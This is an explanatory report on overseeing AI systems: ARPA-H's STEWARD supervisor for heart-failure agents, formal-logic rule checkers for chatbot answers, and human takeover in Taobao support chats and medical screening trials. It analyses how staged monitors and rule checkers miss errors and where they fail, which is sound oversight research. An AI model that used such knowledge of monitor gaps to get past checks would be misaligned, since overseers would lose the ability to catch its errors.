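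### ADVOCATE and its supervisory agent

The most ambitious plan for one AI to supervise another is ADVOCATE, a programme of ARPA-H, the US government's agency for high-risk health research. ARPA-H describes it as a four-year, $62.7 million programme. In September 2026 the agency awarded contracts for AI agents that will care for people with heart failure between appointments, and for a separate agent to supervise them. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, so requiring one to approve every recommendation would not solve the shortage.

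Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc are building the patient-facing agents. These are meant to do what a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as recognising that a patient is getting worse or increasing a dose, and to bring in the care team when needed. Atman Health and UpDoc plan to have explicit rules, rather than a language model, control clinical actions. Hodson (2026), in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*, quotes Atman Health's chief medical officer as saying that one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

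Stanford University is building the supervisor, called STEWARD, with $14.9 million from the programme. It will have three stages, each using more computing power than the one before:

1. Outlier filtering looks for unusual cases. According to Vuong (2026), in *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare*, the system compares the patient and the recommendation with data from clinical trials, or with past decisions and guidelines where no trial data exist.
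2. Rule-based screening checks the information behind the recommendation, including medical history, doses and drug interactions.
3. An auditing agent examines the reasoning in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim, which a person can inspect.

Suppose a patient-facing agent recommends a higher dose of a drug that can raise potassium. The first stage might flag that the patient is much older and has worse kidney function than the people in the trials. The second could compare the dose with his latest potassium result. The third might find that the agent had called his potassium normal based on a three-month-old test, and cite both that result and the latest one.

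Neither ARPA-H nor Vuong explains whether a recommendation that passes the early stages still gets the full audit. This could matter more than the quality of the audit. Suppose the three stages catch 40, 50 and 80 percent of errors, independently of one another. If every recommendation goes through all three stages and any stage can stop it, they catch 94 percent of errors. If the audit covers only what the first two stages flag, and its result is final, they catch 56 percent. The second design is much cheaper, which is usually the reason for building a system in stages.

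Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that Haider Warraich, who has managed the programme for ARPA-H, called the supervisor the harder of the two systems to build. But Akshay Chaudhari, one of the Stanford leaders, told Vuong that it is "usually harder to be an artist than to be the critic". Chaudhari is right about errors visible in the evidence, such as a dose too high for the patient's kidneys, but checking is no easier when the supervisor has the same incomplete record as the system it checks.

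The supervisor may also share some weaknesses with an agent it monitors. OpenAI is a partner in Stanford's project and has also joined the initiative led by UpDoc (2026). If both teams build on OpenAI's models, their systems could tend to make the same mistakes. UpDoc's rules should limit the harm if they cover the case and receive correct data.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate the technology and its effect on patients, so the developers won't be evaluating their own work. Duke University will test the agents across five health systems, and Kaiser Permanente plans trials that randomly assign patients or sites. Both will work with real electronic record systems, where missing data are common.

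The patient-facing teams must apply to the FDA within 24 months of the award, by about September 2028. Atman Health plans to start with a study at one centre in shadow mode, where the system's recommendations do not affect care. At month 12, it plans to apply for permission to test its device in patients. Fierce Healthcare reported before the awards that ARPA-H would drop the weaker teams after a year and begin local deployment after two. The whole project, including FDA approval, was to take 39 months, which would now mean the end of 2029.

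STEWARD still needs clinical studies and work with the FDA. Its team hopes the agency will recognise it as a tool for developing medical devices, so that others could use it to monitor their own systems. Before that, the team will have to show how many of the agents' real errors it catches, including omissions, and how many correct recommendations it stops. The team will also need to find out what happens after an alarm. If a warning about potassium arrives at night when no clinician is available, the system must be able to hold the dose change until one is. Otherwise, the patient may take the tablet before anyone reads the warning.

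## Can written rules and formal logic check an answer?

An AI judge may pass a refund promise one time and fail the same promise the next. Ordinary software that applies a written rule gives the same verdict every time, and anyone can look up which rule produced it. Many answers from shops and clinics depend on written rules, such as a returns policy or a maximum dose. Connecting those rules to what people write is the difficult part, and it still takes a language model.

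### Two ways to divide the work

In one design, the language model proposes an answer or action, which must pass a fixed set of rules. *interwhen* (2026) gives an example from a test retailer that may refund cancelled orders only to the original payment method. When the AI tries to cancel an order, a model identifies how the customer paid and where the refund would go. A short program compares the two and, if they differ, sends the AI an explanation.

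In the other design, the language model handles only the conversation. It reads the customer's message and fills in a form with the facts. A rule engine, a program that applies rules to facts, then decides whether to pay, and the model writes the reply. The model can still misstate the decision, so the shop should use fixed wording or check the final message.

Letting the rules decide leaves less to the model but requires a rule for every case the system handles. A system can have fewer rules if they only approve or block what the model proposes, because they need to cover only what the AI must not do.

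### A refund on day 35

Suppose the shop's policy is that a refund is due if and only if the item is faulty, or it is unopened and at most 30 days have passed since the purchase. Let R mean that a refund is due, F that the item is faulty, U that it is unopened, and D the number of days. Then

R ↔ F ∨ (U ∧ D ≤ 30)

where ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

A customer writes that she has never opened the headphones she bought and no longer wants them, and mentions that the box has a small dent. The AI promises her a refund. A language model extracts U = true and F = false from her message and turns the promise into the claim R = true. Software calculates D = 35 from the order record. The check then runs as follows:

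1. 35 is more than 30, so D ≤ 30 is false.
2. U ∧ D ≤ 30 is therefore false, even though the headphones are unopened.
3. F is also false, so everything to the right of ↔ is false.
4. R must then be false, which contradicts the promise, and the software blocks the reply.

If the model misclassifies the dent in the box as a fault, it extracts F = true. The right-hand side is then true, so R is true, and the software approves a refund the customer is not owed.

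| Extracted facts | What follows from the policy | Verdict on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Not faulty, unopened, day 35 | No refund is due | Contradicted |
| Faulty, unopened, day 35 | A refund is due | Proved |
| Fault unknown, unopened, day 35 | It depends on whether there is a fault | Undecided |

A program called a solver can check a promise against hundreds of rules at once. It searches for a combination of values that makes the rules, the facts and the promise all true. If none exists, the promise contradicts the policy. To prove that the promise follows from the policy, the solver replaces the promise with its opposite and shows that no combination of values makes everything true.

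The proof about the dented box has no errors, but a proof shows only that the answer follows from the encoded rules and the stated facts. If any of those rules or facts are wrong, the answer may be wrong too.

### Obeying the rules and solving the problem

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks an AI's plan against rules, then checks each action again before the AI takes it. In an airline test, for example, the AI cannot cancel a booking until it has confirmed that the customer has not already flown on it.

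The system broke none of the encoded rules with any of the four language models. A monitor that enforces those rules should produce this result, because the same rules defined what counted as a violation. The result is little evidence of whether the rules matched the airline's policy, and the researchers had to correct some wrong rules and add missing ones while auditing their results.

The share of tasks completed is more informative. On simulated airline and retail tasks, it ranged from 35 to 90 percent depending on the model and the test. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system completed 88 percent of the airline tasks. On its own, the model completed 52 percent without breaking a rule. The plan probably helps, because it gives the AI something else to try after it is blocked. The system raised the cost per airline task from 32 to 80 cents.

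*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) tests a system in which the rules themselves determine the answer, using airline baggage fees. A model extracted the facts, such as the weight of each bag, and a solver calculated the total. With three of the four models, the solver got 94 to 100 percent of the totals exactly right. The same models got at most 38 percent right when they read the policy and calculated the total themselves. Rewording the requests to sound cheerful or frustrated made little difference to the solver's accuracy.

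A rule that controls payments does not stop the AI from promising a refund in the chat, and the company may be liable for the promise. Checking the promise requires translating the AI's sentence into logic.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Since August 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has sold a checker that uses formal logic to test chatbot answers against written rules. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model splits a policy document into passages and translates them into variables and rules, which experts at the customer's company can correct. When a chatbot produces an answer, three language models each translate it into facts and a claim. By default, the checker gives a verdict only if all three translations agree. A solver then tests the claim against the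 rules and cites the ones behind its verdict.

The checker is built to approve very few wrong answers. The researchers, nearly all at AWS, tested it three times on each of 563 questions and answers about public documents. They compared it with AI judges that all had to approve an answer for it to pass.

| | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker, three translations | 10 of 558 | 169 of 1,131 | 99.4% |
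| Amazon's checker, one translation | 27 of 558 | 317 of 1,131 | 98.4% |
| Three AI judges | 30 of 558 | 366 of 1,131 | 98.2% |

Soundness here is 1 minus the number of wrong approvals divided by all decisions, or 1 − 10/1,689. This figure is easy to misread because, as with agreement rates, a useless checker can score well. A checker that approved nothing would get 100 percent. This checker had an excellent detection rate of 98 percent, but its false alarm rate was 85 percent if every answer it declined to approve counts as flagged.

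AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" when it launched Automated Reasoning checks (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). In the researchers' test, the version with 99.4 percent soundness recognised only 15 percent of the correct responses.

At the same rates, the shop with 1,000 replies, 50 of them wrong, would release about 143, of which one would be wrong. The other 857 would need to be rewritten or checked by a person. Fewer than 6 percent of those would be wrong, compared with 5 percent of the original 1,000, so reviewing them would be almost as monotonous as reviewing every reply.

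Much of the checker's advantage over the judges comes from translating three times. With a single translation, it was about as strict as the three judges together. The test is also somewhat artificial. The researchers made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition, and real chatbots may make different mistakes.

One way to reduce false alarms is to have people correct the rules. After someone spent several hours correcting the translation of Ryanair's refund policy into rules, the share of correct answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 percent, and the number of wrong answers approved fell from two to none. However, the test included only 18 wrong answers, and the person making the corrections could see about two-thirds of the test cases, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be substantial.

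The chatbot can also try again. The checker can return two scenarios, one in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong, and the chatbot can add the missing condition. For the headphones, it might write that a refund is due only if they are faulty. Three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent on policies from six businesses. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which a customer in a chat would notice.

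The checker also doesn't block anything itself. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it only reports its findings, and the customer's own software must determine how to handle them.

### Rules for medicines

Hospitals have long used rules to check prescriptions. An interaction rule warns a doctor who chooses a drug that could react badly with another the patient takes. A dosing rule compares the dose with a limit, often adjusted for age or test results. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* describes triggers such as more than 1,000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin three times a day, or a blood potassium threshold of 5 millimoles per litre. Pharmacists draft each rule, and a committee that includes physicians and pharmacologists approves the trigger, the severity and the suggested action.

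Two of the companies in the ADVOCATE heart-failure programme plan to put rules like these around a language model. According to Atman Health, as reported by Hodson, its model reads records and talks to patients, while a separate engine makes every clinical decision. The company says the engine contains more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. The engine checks for reasons not to give a drug before proposing one, and records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation.

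According to ARPA-H, UpDoc uses a rule system, built by clinicians, that checks every action the AI proposes against approved protocols before it happens. The consultancy Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a narrower UpDoc product, software for managing insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes.

Suppose a patient's potassium is too high for a larger dose of his heart medicine. UpDoc's language model might still propose the increase, but the system's rules should reject it, while Atman Health's engine should never propose it. Both systems need his latest test result. This is how they are designed to work, and trials will have to show whether they do. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that UpDoc plans independent studies comparing its agent's reasoning with that of cardiologists.

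The best available support for Atman Health's approach comes from an experiment on lung cancer treatment. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, gave a small language model and a rule engine the same facts about each patient and had each choose which part of a treatment guideline applied. The engine's choice matched the clinicians' plan 79.9 percent of the time. The model's matched at most 59.5 percent of the time, even when it was given the guideline's rules. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help. A much larger model might close some of the gap.

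### Mistranslated policies

A small translation error can change the verdict. If the translator writes the refund policy with "if" instead of "if and only if", promising a refund on day 35 no longer contradicts it, because the customer might be owed one for some other reason. The verdict becomes "undecided", and a shop that blocks only contradictions would send the promise to the customer.

Language models often make such slips. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026), small models translated statements from a general logic test. The best one, trained specifically for the task, matched the reference translation on its first try 44 percent of the time. Larger models should do better, but company policies are also messier than test sentences. Ryanair's policy first denies refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated,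 then lists exceptions such as denied boarding in a later section. The automatic translation turned both into absolute rules, so the checker rejected a correct answer about denied boarding.

One remedy is to have a model translate each formal rule back into ordinary language and compare the translation with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on rules about who may open which files. The comparison caught 94.6 percent of 650 planted errors and flagged 4.5 percent of the correct rules. This method cannot help when the original is ambiguous. For example, Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify, and only the airline can settle that.

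### Missing rules

A checker cannot enforce a condition that nobody encoded. AWS gives the example of a student who claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the checker may approve the claim.

Missing rules may also explain the worst result in Nair and colleagues' study. On income tax questions, their method got 31 percent right with all four models, regardless of size. The identical scores suggest that the problem was in the rules the models shared, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of the policies they encoded. Even so, the models did worse without the rules, getting at most 10 percent right.

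He and colleagues looked for gaps by checking that every enforceable clause in each policy had a rule. This took a few hours per policy and is well worth doing, but it won't reveal unwritten staff practices.

### False facts

Rules can also turn a small error in the facts into a confident wrong decision. When Lu and colleagues kept the same rules but replaced the structured patient facts with a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the cancer's stage, the engine's agreement with the clinicians' plans fell from 67.0 to 24.7 percent.

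Where possible, facts should therefore come from records. The rule gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) checks each change to an airline booking against the current database. But records can also be wrong. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes a hospital where the medication list may show only what the pharmacy dispensed, so staff still have to ask patients what they take.

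How the software treats a missing fact matters as much. Amazon's solver leaves the fact open and may return "undecided". Nair and colleagues' method can fill gaps with default assumptions, which is convenient for questions about baggage. For the man with the swollen leg, a default of "no recent surgery" would approve the draft that put him in danger. A clinic's rules should treat surgery as unknown until the record has loaded.

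### Exceptions that need judgement

Some conditions have no precise test. *PROBE* (2026) wrote 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking service, and fixed checks were enough for 16. The other four initially needed a language model's judgement, for example to decide whether a customer had explicitly confirmed a change.

Formal logic adds little when applying a rule depends entirely on a judgement the model has to make. If a rule bans working under the influence of alcohol, for example, a solver has nothing left to work out once the model has decided whether someone was drunk. Nair and colleagues also tested their method on workplace rules such as this one. It was right 93 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 95 to 96 percent for the models alone.

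Even the refund policy requires judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as faulty. The shop can let the software check the 30-day limit and send disputed faults to an employee. The employee can also make an exception for a customer who was in hospital on day 30, which a strict rule would not allow.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many warnings, and drug-interaction rules are the best-documented case. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts (92 percent) in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates from 49 to 96 percent across health systems.

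Doctors who override a warning may still act on it. In the Saudi hospital, doctors explained 60 percent of overrides by saying they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. But doctors are right to ignore many warnings. The same review describes a medical centre where doctors received 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. If overriding becomes a habit, doctors may also dismiss the few warnings that matter. More selective rules later cut the number of alerts at the centre by 75 percent.

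Rules that block an AI's action avoid this problem only if the AI can find an acceptable alternative. If all blocked actions go to a nurse for approval, she will soon click through them too. A clinic should reserve blocks for serious harm and count how often staff overrule each one.

### Upkeep

Rules go out of date, and their owners may not notice. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* reports that maintenance is important but often neglected, and that even the most advanced hospitals struggle with it. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* cites a 2016 analysis that found signs of widespread malfunctions in these systems and concluded that existing testing and monitoring were inadequate to catch the malfunctions before they reached users.

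*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which ordinary errors about how a patient takes a drug caused false or missing alerts. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the rest of the body. Missing alerts are harder to find than false ones because users see nothing to report.

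Someone therefore has to be responsible for keeping the rules up to date. *Establishment, maintenance and application effect analysis of the prescription pre-review system* describes a Chinese hospital where pharmacists lead this work with support from engineers. A shop needs the same arrangement on a smaller scale. If it cut its return period from 60 days to 30 but left 60 in the rules, the checker would prove that an unopened coat bought 40 days ago qualified for a refund. Running a few fixed test cases after every policy change, including one on day 30 and one on day 31, would expose that mistake in seconds.

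## What happened when people handled only the harder cases?

In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI system handle some customers' chats on its shopping site Taobao by itself, while support workers watched and could take over. In the company's assistant experiment earlier that year, people had stayed in charge of the chats. Because Alibaba randomly chose which workers would supervise the AI, this is one of the few good tests in customer service of having people step in only when needed. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

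### The Taobao experiment

From August 15 to 31, 302 workers had the AI and 345 did not. Only 5.8 percent of the study's 680,676 chats concerned standard problems with a written procedure and were therefore eligible for the AI. Workers with the AI supervised it on the eligible chats and answered all the others themselves, often with about three chats open at once.

Two programs monitored the AI. One looked for frustration in the customer's messages and the other for requests beyond the AI's abilities. Either could hand the chat to the worker, who then had to finish it. The worker could also take over at any time.

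In an example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem with it. A worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

Eligible chats were about 15.5 percent shorter with the AI. The researchers reported 16.8 percent because they analysed the logarithm of chat length and read the result directly as a percentage. The gap between the two figures is wider for larger changes, and the table below uses the converted figures.

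Customers' ratings of the eligible chats fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. That rise could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a rise of about five percentage points, so the result is only mildly reassuring. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 percentage points and statistically significant.

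The workers' other chats improved slightly, with length falling by 1.8 percent and ratings rising by 0.091 points. With the AI, workers switched away from these chats a little less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other customers. The saving per chat was small, but there were 16 times as many of these chats as eligible ones, so they probably account for most of the total time saved. Across all chats, average length fell by about 3 percent, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts.

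Chat length is the time from the start to the end of a chat, not the time a worker spends on it. Wang and colleagues do not estimate how many working hours the AI saved.

### When a person took over

The researchers compared 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that workers without the AI had handled from start to finish.

| Who ended up with the chat | Share of AI chats | Length | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating (points) |
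|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, after a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| A person, after the software detected frustration | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 | −0.928 |
| A person, who stepped in before the software did | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 (P < 0.1) | −0.524 |
| The AI, with no escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.858 |

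The AI needed a person in 65 percent of the chats that Alibaba had selected as suitable for it. Because so few chats were eligible, the AI covered only about 2 percent of all chats. Nearly three-quarters of the chats it finished alone were about payments.

After technical failures, the workers did as well as if they had handled the chat from the start, although the whole chat, including the AI's part, was longer. After frustration, they did much worse. (The researchers give the increase in length as 40.8 percent, which converts to 50.)

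The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on escalations to find bad answers. In these chats, neither the software nor the worker saw a reason to step in, but customers were almost as unhappy as those who had become openly frustrated. Weighted by the number of chats, this row accounts for about two-thirds of the AI's total loss in ratings. Because repeat contacts did not rise, Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI solved the problems as often as people did but communicated less well. That may be right, but nobody checked whether its answers were correct.

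### Did people step in too late?

Escalations over customer frustration tended to come late in the chat, while technical escalations and workers' own decisions to step in came much earlier. Judging by the averages, frustrated customers had exchanged roughly seven rounds of messages with the AI before a worker joined, compared with about three in technical escalations. By then the worker had to deal with the customer's anger as well as the original problem.

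Wang and colleagues also think that workers made less effort with frustrated customers because they saw little hope of winning them back. Workers sent these customers an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in technical escalations. A language model rated the workers as proactive in 44 percent of these chats, compared with 57 percent of technical escalations. It gave them lower scores for asking questions and offering solutions, but about the same score for empathy.

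These differences are fairly small, and some have explanations other than low effort, so the evidence that workers put in little effort is weaker than the evidence that they joined late. Workers have less to ask when a customer has already explained the problem to the AI several times. They also contributed a smaller share of the conversation (43 percent, compared with 65 percent), but that share automatically falls when the AI has been talking for longer.

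Pay may have encouraged workers to wait before intervening. They earned a quality bonus on their own chats, but their pay for eligible chats depended on volume, whether they or the AI solved the problem. A worker with two other customers waiting therefore had little financial reason to step in early.

Wang and colleagues discuss having some workers only supervise the AI, so that they notice trouble sooner. But these workers would spend their days with angry customers and might lose touch with ordinary cases. The improvement in workers' other chats might also disappear. Alibaba did not test this arrangement.

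### How far to trust the comparison

Alibaba randomly chose which workers had the AI, but whether a chat ended in frustration was not random. The researchers matched chats on features such as the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the tone and urgency of the first message. These features describe the start of a chat, but the escalation groups depend on what happened during it.

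Some customers would have become angry even if a person had handled the chat, for example because the answer was no. The frustration group contains only chats that went badly, while the chats matched to them include many that went well. Some of the 0.928-point drop would therefore appear even if the AI had done nothing wrong. The same problem affects the comparison between early and late takeovers, because workers may have stepped in early on chats that were easier to save. To measure the effect of timing, Alibaba could randomly vary how much frustration triggers an alarm.

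For the chats that the AI finished alone, the bias should be in the opposite direction. Nobody had noticed any trouble in these chats, so they should have been easier than their matches and received higher ratings. Their ratings were much lower, so the AI may have reduced them by even more than 0.858 points.

The AI dates from May 2024. Current systems would probably finish far more than 35 percent of these chats and may annoy fewer customers. But people would still find it difficult to take over after the AI had failed, and the chats they took over would probably be harder on average.

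### Mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence from healthcare is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI helped decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. European screening programmes normally use two, so the trial tested removing the second radiologist from most cases. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

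The software gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or below, and two read each of the 7.2 percent that scored 10. The 0.7 percent that the software failed to score went through the usual process. For scores of 8 or above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the marks.

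| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With the AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings, and screening found 29 percent more cancers. The rate of false alarms barely changed, at 1.5 percent with the AI and 1.4 percent without it.

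The main test was how many cancers doctors found within two years of a screening and before the next one, since some of these are cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported that the rate was 12 percent lower with the AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.41). The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, so it passed narrowly.

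Screening found 80.5 percent of the known cancers with the AI and 73.8 percent without it. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer found afterwards, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman, and treating those does only harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early cancers most associated with unnecessary treatment, which is encouraging. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

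The radiologists often overruled the software. It flagged about 1 percent of mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was obviously false. They called back only 38.9 percent of them. If the clinics had called back every woman with a score of 10, there would have been more than 3,300 false alarms instead of 772.

The radiologists did much better than the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages. One reason may be experience, since 11 of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. They also formed a view of the images before seeing the software's marks. And they could learn from follow-up tests whether the women they called back had cancer, whereas a doctor who approves a bad message may never hear what happened next.

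The trial cannot separate the effect of removing the second reader from the effect of the scores and marks. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, which combines several studies, suggests that the scores and marks led to the detection of the extra cancers. Methods that used AI to decide how much reading a mammogram needed found about as many cancers as before (a ratio of 1.02). Showing AI marks to a single reader may have increased detection by about 31 percent, but that estimate comes from only two studies and is very uncertain.

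The results also come from one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI product. Other programmes report similar gains, but their methods were less rigorous. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Denmark's national programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, compared with 7.0 without it. With AI, the programme also had fewer false alarms and 33.5 percent less reading work.

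At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so it did not test whether AI can clear low-risk patients alone. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI (*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a study of 30,724 past examinations in Norway. It estimated that sending only high-risk images to a radiologist would cut human reading by about 70 percent and miss 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found. Nobody would read some of the images, because dropping the second of two readers can cut readings by at most half. A programme would have to decide whether missing those cancers was acceptable, and the estimate still needs testing on new patients.

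### Eye examinations without a specialist

In a few areas, AI already clears patients without a specialist's review. The oldest example is screening for diabetic eye disease, in which diabetes damages the retina and can cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to diagnose the disease from photographs without a specialist (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023, *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*). Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now calls it LumineticsCore. In the 900-person trial that supported the authorisation, it detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease.

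Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, tested an autonomous system of this kind at an eye clinic in Bangladesh. They randomly chose 51 days on which the clinic used the AI's diagnoses and 54 on which it did not. On AI days, the system examined 494 patients who had diabetes but no symptoms or history of the eye disease. The 331 patients it cleared could finish their visit without seeing a specialist. The others saw one because the AI had found signs of disease or the photographs were not good enough.

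The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour on AI days and 1.14 on other days, an increase of 40 percent. Specialists saw about 1.12 diabetes patients an hour on both kinds of day, so the whole gain came from patients whose visits the AI completed without a specialist. Among patients who had taken the AI examination, those who went on to a specialist had an average complexity score of 2.80 on AI days and 1.06 on other days. Because the specialists' cases were more complex on AI days, keeping the same pace may have been an achievement.

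Measured against human graders, the system caught 93.9 percent of cases and correctly cleared 84.0 percent of healthy patients. At those rates, about five of the 331 patients it cleared would have had the disease. Annual screening would provide another chance to detect it, so missing it once is less dangerous than missing a blood clot.

The trial had only three specialists, and people from the system's maker helped run it. The clinic also had far more patients than it could see, so other patients immediately took the free places. A clinic with fixed appointments would have to change its schedule to get the same benefit.

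*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that systems like this one, which work without a specialist, serve more patients but lose the continual feedback that experts' corrections provide.

### Skin lesions in the NHS

The NHS has started to allow something similar for suspected skin cancer. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) conditionally approved a system called DERM for three years while the NHS and the company collect more evidence. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a special lens. If DERM classifies the lesion as benign, the patient receives advice on what to watch for and can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the picture. If DERM flags the lesion as possible cancer or an early form of it, a dermatologist reviews the case.

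Using AI to screen urgent skin cancer referrals is attractive because only 6 percent turn out to be cancer. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, more than 650,000 people were referred in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them did not get an answer within the 28-day standard. NHS England forecasts that DERM could discharge around 30 percent of cases, but NICE found it unclear whether the system would free up dermatologists' time for other patients.

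NICE judged that DERM may detect cancer about as accurately as a dermatologist. But most of the evidence comes from people with white skin, so a health professional must also check the results of patients with black or brown skin. Lay members of NICE's committee worried about any patient being assessed by AI without such a check, because a missed skin cancer can be fatal.

According to NICE, DERM costs £30 per referral, and a second opinion from the company's own dermatologist costs £17 more. If one in every 1,000 lesions DERM discharged was a cancer, having a dermatologist review them all would cost £17,000 per cancer found if the dermatologist caught every cancer, and £34,000 if they caught half. Whether review is worth its cost therefore depends mainly on how often DERM misses a cancer, which the three-year evaluation should reveal.

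### Companies that brought people back

Companies' accounts of replacing support staff are much weaker evidence than these trials. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as much as human agents did, and cut repeat enquiries by 25 percent. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept using the AI but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

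Klarna made both statements, and they are hard to reconcile. Quality may have fallen after the first month, or satisfaction scores and repeat enquiries may not have reflected what customers disliked. The Taobao results make the second explanation plausible, at least for repeat enquiries, because in chats the AI finished alone, ratings fell sharply while repeat enquiries barely changed.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union replied that calls were rising and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs. The reversal is good evidence that the bank misjudged its staffing needs, but weak evidence of how well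 the AI answered customers.

Reversals also make better news stories than successes, so a list of them cannot show how often such projects fail. Alibaba, for example, gave its AI to all its support workers the day after the experiment ended, despite the lower ratings.

### What carries over between the sectors

AI scoring doesn't change the mammogram that the radiologist sees, but a customer who has argued with a chatbot for ten minutes reaches the support worker in a worse state than one who went straight to a person. Customer service should therefore copy the Swedish trial where it can and choose the cases for people before the AI replies to the customer. In the shop, the software could send disputes about faulty goods straight to an employee and leave questions about delivery times to the AI.

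The same applies to a clinic that lets an AI talk to patients. Its handovers would be more like Taobao's than a radiologist's. A patient who has heard from the AI that his swollen leg is probably a strain may not wait for the nurse, and if he does, she would have to undo that reassurance before she could help him.

The success of autonomous eye screening carries over less well to written advice. A good photograph of the retina contains nearly everything the system needs, and the software can reject a bad one. A patient who writes about a sore leg may not mention the operation that makes it dangerous. The eye and skin systems also have one narrow task and clear only patients who appear healthy. A clinic could limit AI in a similar way when handling messages, for example by letting it answer questions about opening hours while a person handles any message that mentions a symptom.

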